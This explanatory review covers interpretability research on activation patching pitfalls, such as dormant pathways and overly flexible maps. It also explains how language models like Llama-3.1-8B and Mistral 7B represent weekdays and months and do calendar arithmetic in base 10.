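A patch can produce the predicted answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that copies its input $x$. It computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value has an output weight of zero and the second is always zero, so only the third contributes to the output.

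Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves the third value alone:

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{5-1}{\sqrt2}\,v = (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The output changes from 1 to 5 because the patch copies a difference from a value that the network doesn't use into a value that is normally inactive. This change could be mistaken for evidence that $v$ normally carries the input.

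They found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. DAS found a direction in the MLP activity of layer 8 that seemed to hold the order of the names. Patching it removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name. But patching the entire MLP slightly increased the preference, and patching only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output removed just 13.5%. This MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to 768 dimensions, so its output weights map at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity to zero.

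Patching a DAS direction in the residual stream worked much better. It reversed the preference, even after a similar removal of the part of the direction that the relevant later heads ignore. Everything that earlier components contribute at that token passes through the stream, so none of it can bypass a patch there.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The group, which includes the developers of DAS, sees such patches as discoveries about how a network represents information. They also doubt that the MLP direction is a good example, because its interchange accuracy was only 4.2%, which they take to mean that DAS found nothing there. In their own run, DAS scored 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

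Makelov and colleagues prefer a graded measure because a model may divide a task among several components, and three components with this much effect would together change the answer. But a graded measure can make a small effect look large. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, which halves the model's preference for that name but doesn't change its answer. Researchers should therefore report both the graded measure and how often the answer changes.

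Wu and colleagues also object that removing the ignored part of a direction can make a good direction fail the test. In the tiny network, the direction of the third value becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2) after the removal, and patching along it turns 1 into 1.8 instead of 5. However, their calculation doesn't rescale this vector to length 1, as the usual patching formula requires. Rescaling it gives 5 again, but the misleading direction $v$ then passes too, because the network's output weights read only one direction and the two rescaled patches are identical. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions.

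The two groups disagree less about practice. Wu and colleagues recommend training DAS on many pairs and testing it on others, and they criticize Makelov and colleagues' second experiment for training on a single pair of facts. Makelov and colleagues' experiment with names did test on new names and sentence templates. For a claim about addition, patching the residual stream is safer, and tracing the weights can show whether the route is active in ordinary runs.

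### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only find linear subspaces, and a model might store a feature in a more complicated way. A researcher could let the search use nonlinear maps, but success would then be much less informative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs lead to different activations and that the activations can be changed to produce any output.

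Suppose a model represents the sum 14 only by its digits, 1 and 4. A nonlinear map could convert those digits to a position on a twelve-month circle, placing 14 at 60° because it is 2 more than 12. Interventions made through that map would look like rotations of a circle in the model, even though only the map contains the circle.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice by reaching 100% interchange accuracy on the task with names in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map is somewhat informative, but there is no principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

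The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, which is a good reason to prefer them. They can still overfit, as the circular probe did with seven weekdays, so a search with a linear map should also be tested on new pairs and compared with an untrained network.

### Edits outside the normal range

The steering experiment in Llama-3.1-8B needed $\alpha = 10$. In the earlier example at period 5, the edit from 7 to 6 has a length of 1.2 when $\alpha = 1$ and 9.7 when $\alpha = 10$. The larger edit puts the number ten times as far from the center as before. Each module also rescales the stream before reading it, so an edit this large makes the rest of the activation relatively smaller.

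Later layers may then respond in ways they never do in ordinary use. Another possible explanation is that the model does use the feature, but other parts of the activation also carry the sum and a small edit can't outweigh them. Feucht and colleagues lean toward this view, suggesting that the features at layer 18 don't fully override later computation. To decide between the explanations, a researcher could repeat the edit at several sizes and compare each with an edit of the same size at a wrong period. If the model uses the feature, even small edits should make the predicted answer somewhat more likely, while edits at the wrong period should not.

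Swapping values between inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a mixture of two real activations may still be unusual. In the tiny network, for example, no input can produce the patched values (3, 2, 1).

The table lists the main artifacts, the check for each, and the doubt that remains after a feature passes:

| Artifact | Check | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unused leftover of text statistics | Remove the feature | Any edit that large might do damage |
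| General damage | Write a new angle and look for the predicted answer, with random and wrong-period controls | The model may use separate clusters instead of angles |
| Smoothness | Patch in a periodic formula, a polynomial and a PCA subspace of equal rank | Other periods might fit as well |
| Wrong or incomplete list of periods | Change one period and leave the others alone | The model may weight the periods unequally |
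| Overfitted subspace | Test on new pairs and repeat the search on an untrained network | The result may hold only for similar prompts |
| Dormant pathway | Patch the residual stream and trace the weights in ordinary runs | The exact calculation may still be unknown |
| Overly flexible map | Use a linear map | The model may store the feature nonlinearly |
| Edit outside the normal range | Use recorded values and edits of several sizes | Mixtures of real activations can also be unusual |

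## Do language models use the calendar circle to do calendar arithmetic?

Several groups have studied how language models answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?", and their results seem to conflict. In two models, moving a day or month around its circle changes the answer, but a closely related model does the sum in base 10.

### How the circles turned up

Engels and colleagues started with sparse autoencoders rather than by fitting a circle to the weekdays. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every direction it uses to rebuild an activation. Describing a circle with two perpendicular axes therefore incurs a high penalty, because most points need both. The penalty is lower with many directions spaced around the circle, because each point then needs only the nearest few. Neighboring directions are similar, so a cluster of similar directions may indicate a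 circle.

For GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the leading principal components. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found circles of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters from layer 8 and found weekdays and months again, but no other clear case.

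They also wanted to know whether such a circle is really one two-dimensional feature and not two simpler ones plotted together. A plane of activations is reducible, in their terms, if some rotation splits it into two coordinates $a$ and $b$ that are either independent (like the latitude and longitude of a place) or never active together (like two breeds of dog). Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so they measured how close each plane $f$ comes:

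$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Big).$$

The first measure is the minimum information that one coordinate, $a$, gives about the other, $b$, over all rotations of the axes. It is zero for a round Gaussian cloud and high for a circle, where knowing $a$ leaves only two possible values of $b$. The second measure is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. If one coordinate is usually zero, a band along the other axis contains most of the points. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value they used, the best band contains only about 22% of the points spread evenly around a circle.

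The calendar circles did well on both measures. But the ring of months in word2vec would do well too, because the measures depend only on where the points lie. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical. GPT-2 has both circles but can't do the arithmetic. It got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, where guessing would get 7 and 12.

### Moving the day named in the question

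Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can do at least some calendar arithmetic. On prompts like "Two days from Monday is", Mistral got 31 of the 49 weekday questions right and Llama got 29. Of the 144 month questions, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. Engels and colleagues therefore ran their interventions on these two models.

They edited only the activation at the token that names the starting day or month, such as "Monday". They used a circular probe to find a plane in that activation, then moved the day to another day's position in the plane. They also replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts, so the circle was the only part of the edited activation that still indicated a day. They then measured how far the model's preference shifted from the old answer to the new one, over 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits.

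In the early layers, moving the day on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation at the day's token. It usually worked better than swapping in the five leading principal components from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

In Mistral's layer 5, they also moved the activation to positions on and off the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from the center of zero to twice the radius. The model's preferred answer depended mainly on the angle. This would happen if the model added days by rotating the angle, but also if it only checked which of the seven days the activation was closest to in direction.

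So in both models, the circle at the input token carries enough information for later layers to determine which day or month the question names. This causal evidence is much stronger than a plot, but it doesn't show that either model adds by moving around the circle, because the edit changes an input before any addition takes place.

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues looked for the answer at the last token. They subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone or the number of days alone. At Mistral's layer 25, the remainder formed a very clear circle of answers in weekday order. They suggested that the late MLP layers might use a Clock or a Pizza. But a model that found the answer another way would still have to prepare to output a weekday, and word statistics are enough to arrange weekdays in a circle.

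Mistral's mistakes don't settle the question either. Adding seven days requires no rotation on a seven-day circle, yet Mistral got "seven days from" wrong for every starting day, answering Sunday for Monday, for example. These errors seem to count against a weekday Clock, but adding twelve months also requires no rotation on a twelve-month circle, and Mistral got that right for eleven of the twelve months.

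### Fourteen, then February

Feucht and colleagues studied where in Llama-3.1-8B the addition happens. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and compared these questions with plain sums.

The model was right every time when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% of the time when it fell in a later year. The pattern was similar for weekdays (95% and 65%) and hours (100% and 61%). Adding four months is the same rotation whether the starting month is January or November, so a model that rotates around a circle should be as accurate for November as for January.

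However, the drop depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave the same model Engels and colleagues' month questions, with offsets of up to twelve, and counted only its scores for month names. The model got 95% of the 144 questions right. Since 78 of them run past December, it must have answered at least 90% of those correctly. With Feucht and colleagues' wording, the corresponding figure is about 67%.

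The better evidence comes from inside the model. Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find subspaces at the last token that hold the starting item, the offset and the answer. The first two are separable just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer just after it:

| Task | Starting item, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
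| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |

The percentages are interchange accuracies on test pairs. After the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 points, which suggests that the MLP has combined the month with the offset. These results show where the calculation happens but not what it is. The weekday subspaces have eight dimensions, more than enough to hold seven days in any arrangement.

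If the model rotated the starting month around a circle, the answer should lie on that circle at layer 18. Using circular probes, Feucht and colleagues found the circle of starting months at the month's token across many layers, but couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

This failure is weak evidence by itself because the probes covered only the five leading principal components. Engels and colleagues had reported that the answer isn't visible in the leading components until the effects of the two inputs are subtracted. A circle could be present at layer 18 in directions with less variance.

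### Moving sums between tasks

A patching experiment by Feucht and colleagues answers that objection. They took the layer 18 activation from a month question and patched it into a plain sum, copying only the subspaces that hold the answers to the two tasks. A patch from "six months after August" made the model output 14. If the activation held only a position on a twelve-month circle, the model could have recovered at most the remainder after division by 12, which is 2.

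A starting month and an offset that add up to 3 lead to March, and so does a pair that adds up to 15. On the circle of months, 3 and 15 are the same point, but the patched model gave different numbers for them. It gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, and the patch never made it output a month.

The model could still hold the sum at layer 18 without using it to answer the month question. To test this, Feucht and colleagues patched in the other direction, putting the activation from 6 + 8 = into an unrelated month question, and the model tended to answer February. Over sums up to 24, it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. It gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks. An arithmetic prompt contains no month, so the patch had no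 calendar position to carry over.

The same method shows that when the model answered incorrectly, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month. For 63% of the questions like "twenty months after October" that it got wrong, patching its activation into a sum still gave the correct total (30 in this example).

The results for weekdays are less clear because we don't know which number the model assigns to each day. The patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5. But the experiment that wrote new angles into the activations worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they can't explain this discrepancy. Choosing a numbering after seeing the results makes it easier to fit the hypothesis to them, so the case for base-10 addition is stronger for months and hours.

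### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP in layer 18 has about 14,000 neurons. Feucht and colleagues picked out those whose output weights lie largely within the DAS subspace for the sum, using a threshold they chose by eye. That left 28 neurons. They then set these neurons to zero and, in a separate run, set all the others in the layer to zero instead:

| Task | Unchanged model | The 28 set to zero | All others set to zero | Chance |
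|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The calendar rows cover offsets of up to one cycle. The second experiment controls well for general damage, since removing 99.8% of the layer's neurons did much less harm than removing the other 0.2%. Most of the remaining addition errors involved large numbers, so the threshold may have missed some neurons with long periods. Setting the 28 neurons to zero also lowered accuracy when the researchers reworded the questions, although they didn't try Engels and colleagues' wording.

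Each of these neurons multiplies two separate readings of the activation, which is useful for combining two inputs. On the hours task, one reading depends mostly on the starting hour and the other mostly on the offset in 17 of the 28 neurons. In one neuron with period 5, the first reading is strong when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The product is therefore large when the sum of the hour and offset leaves a remainder of 1.

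Each neuron with a given period adds an arrow on the circle for that period, with a length that depends on how active the neuron is. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows on the period-5 circle add up to one that points close to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The arrows on the period-2 circle point to even. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons for odd and even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbors, as expected if those neurons distinguish 22 from 21 and 23.

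Llama-3.1-8B calculates with circles that suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. It is less clear whether to call the method a Clock, because the individual neurons look like detectors for simple patterns in the inputs, while their combined output is an angle that represents the sum.

These findings are limited to one model and to forward addition, not questions such as "what month is four months before July?". Feucht and colleagues also had to push the activation ten times as far from the center as normal when they steered with base-10 angles. They didn't study how the model converts 14 to February. The circle of answers appears during or after that step, so the model could still use the calendar circle there.

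### How both results can hold

Suppose the question is "what day is two days after Monday?", and a researcher moves the model's activation for Monday to Thursday's place on the weekday circle. A model that rotates would start at Thursday, turn two sevenths of a circle, and arrive at Saturday. A model that adds ordinary numbers would also arrive at Saturday, because it would read the edited activation as Thursday, look up its number, say 4, add 2, and convert 6 back to a day.

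The two models give the same answer for every starting day and offset, so editing the starting day can't distinguish them. In the second model, the circle only labels the day, and the addition is done without it. Engels and colleagues showed that the language models use this label. Feucht and colleagues looked at a later layer and a different token, and found what Llama-3.1-8B does next.

Haim and McNamee show that an edit can have this effect without using a circle. At the month token, they added the average difference between two months' activations, such as February's and January's. They made similar edits for the number of months and, separately, for the predicted answer at the last token. Edits to the month or the number worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and edits to the answer worked in the last third. They found this division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen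 2.5 7B, and for weekday and clock questions.

This suggests that all three models keep the inputs available for a while and then switch to producing an answer, but it doesn't show that Mistral and Qwen also add in base 10. Engels and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between the models may also explain part of the conflict. The obvious test is to repeat the patch from a month question into a plain sum with the other models.

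### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If a model treated the weekday circle as continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time such as late Monday. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral 7B. At layer 30, "very late on Monday" shifted the activation toward Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" shifted it toward Sunday.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B runs continuously through the week, using prompts that gave a clock time and a day. If it did, the hours of one day would span the whole gap to the next, which is between 44° and 60°. The largest shift was 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represents the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the weekday circle.

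They also checked whether the small shifts affect the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved Wednesday up to halfway toward a neighboring day. On a continuous circle, a shift of half a day should change the predicted time by about 12 hours. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same length off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This control shows that the test can detect an effect.

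A point between two days might instead mean that the model is unsure which day is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly they favored one day. As the two days became equally likely, the activations didn't move around the circle to the midpoint. They stayed in line with one day or the other and moved 21 to 27% closer to the center. (Averaging the two groups would have produced a false midpoint.)

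The gaps also stayed mostly empty across 32,799 web excerpts. The typical spread of each day's activations was 0.65 times the circle's radius, and it fell to 0.23 times the radius after the researchers subtracted the shift common to all seven days.

Gupta and colleagues call this arrangement spokes because of how strongly layer 28 responds to a tiny change in the weekday's activation at layer 2. They found that the response was weakest at the seven weekdays and stronger between them, and that the seven areas of weak response extended outward from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that networks tend to be less sensitive around the activations they normally produce, so Gupta and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of seven separate states.

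The contrast in sensitivity is large only for changes along the circle. Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive to these changes at points between the days as at the days themselves, and Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were 1.12 for Llama and 1.30 for Mistral 7B. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio was 1.3 along the circle and close to 1 in other directions.

Some words do seem to fall in the gaps. Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January, in the clusters from Mistral's autoencoder. Gupta and colleagues could not have seen this in their web excerpts, because every excerpt they used to test the gaps ended in the name of a day. Word statistics would also put "winter" near December and January, so its position doesn't show that the model moves continuously from one month to the next.

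### Steering early and steering late

Other experiments seemed to show a continuous circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) took activations from Llama 3.1 8B at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. When they moved the activation along the curve from one day to another in 50 steps, the probability passed smoothly through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors.

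To measure the difference, they drew a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities for each answer. They defined the distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ as

$$d(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i},$$

which is 0 when the two are identical. They added up the distance from the curve of normal outputs along each path:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
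| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backward, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the second curve. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the first curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For months, the figures were 0.75 and 0.32.

This is good evidence that the late activations and the outputs have matching shapes, but weaker evidence that the points between days mean anything, because Wurgaft and colleagues interpolated both curves. Between Monday and Tuesday, the "normal" outputs are a smooth blend of the two days' averages, whether or not the model ever produces such a blend on its own. Letters and ages showed a similar advantage even though they form open curves, so the benefit doesn't depend on a circle.

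If the days lay on a flat circle and the model read only the angle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would still pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. With Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154°, the halfway point is at 77°, between Tuesday at 51° and Wednesday at 103°. The jumps along the straight line skip these two days, which suggests that each day also has directions of its own outside the plane. This fits with seven separate states.

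Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering on the same kind of arithmetic questions, using a curve fitted at layer 2 to the token that names the starting day. The output changed in steps, as in their other early-layer tests. When they steered at the last token in layer 28, the output changed smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers that remain. Only a few follow layer 28, so a small movement there passes almost directly into the output scores, whereas the many layers after layer 2 can shrink or amplify it. The two tests differ in token as well as layer, but in their tests on other sentences the steps also became sharper as the signal passed through more layers.

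The two results are therefore compatible, but they concern different questions. By layer 28, the model has already done the addition, so smooth steering there shows how it turns an answer into probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the shapes would be complete. They acknowledge that all their experiments change the output directly, not an intermediate step of the calculation. Everyone who wrote the base-10 study also co-wrote this one, so they presumably see no conflict between the two.

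Gupta and colleagues caution that the scores for weekday names account for a substantial part of the sensitivity pattern, although the pattern remained when they excluded those names from the output. They don't know what makes a network insensitive in some regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations the network normally produces. A different curve through the seven points might also give different results between the days. Weekdays are an easy case for finding separate states because there are only seven of them, so they propose repeating the tests on something that varies continuously, such as color.
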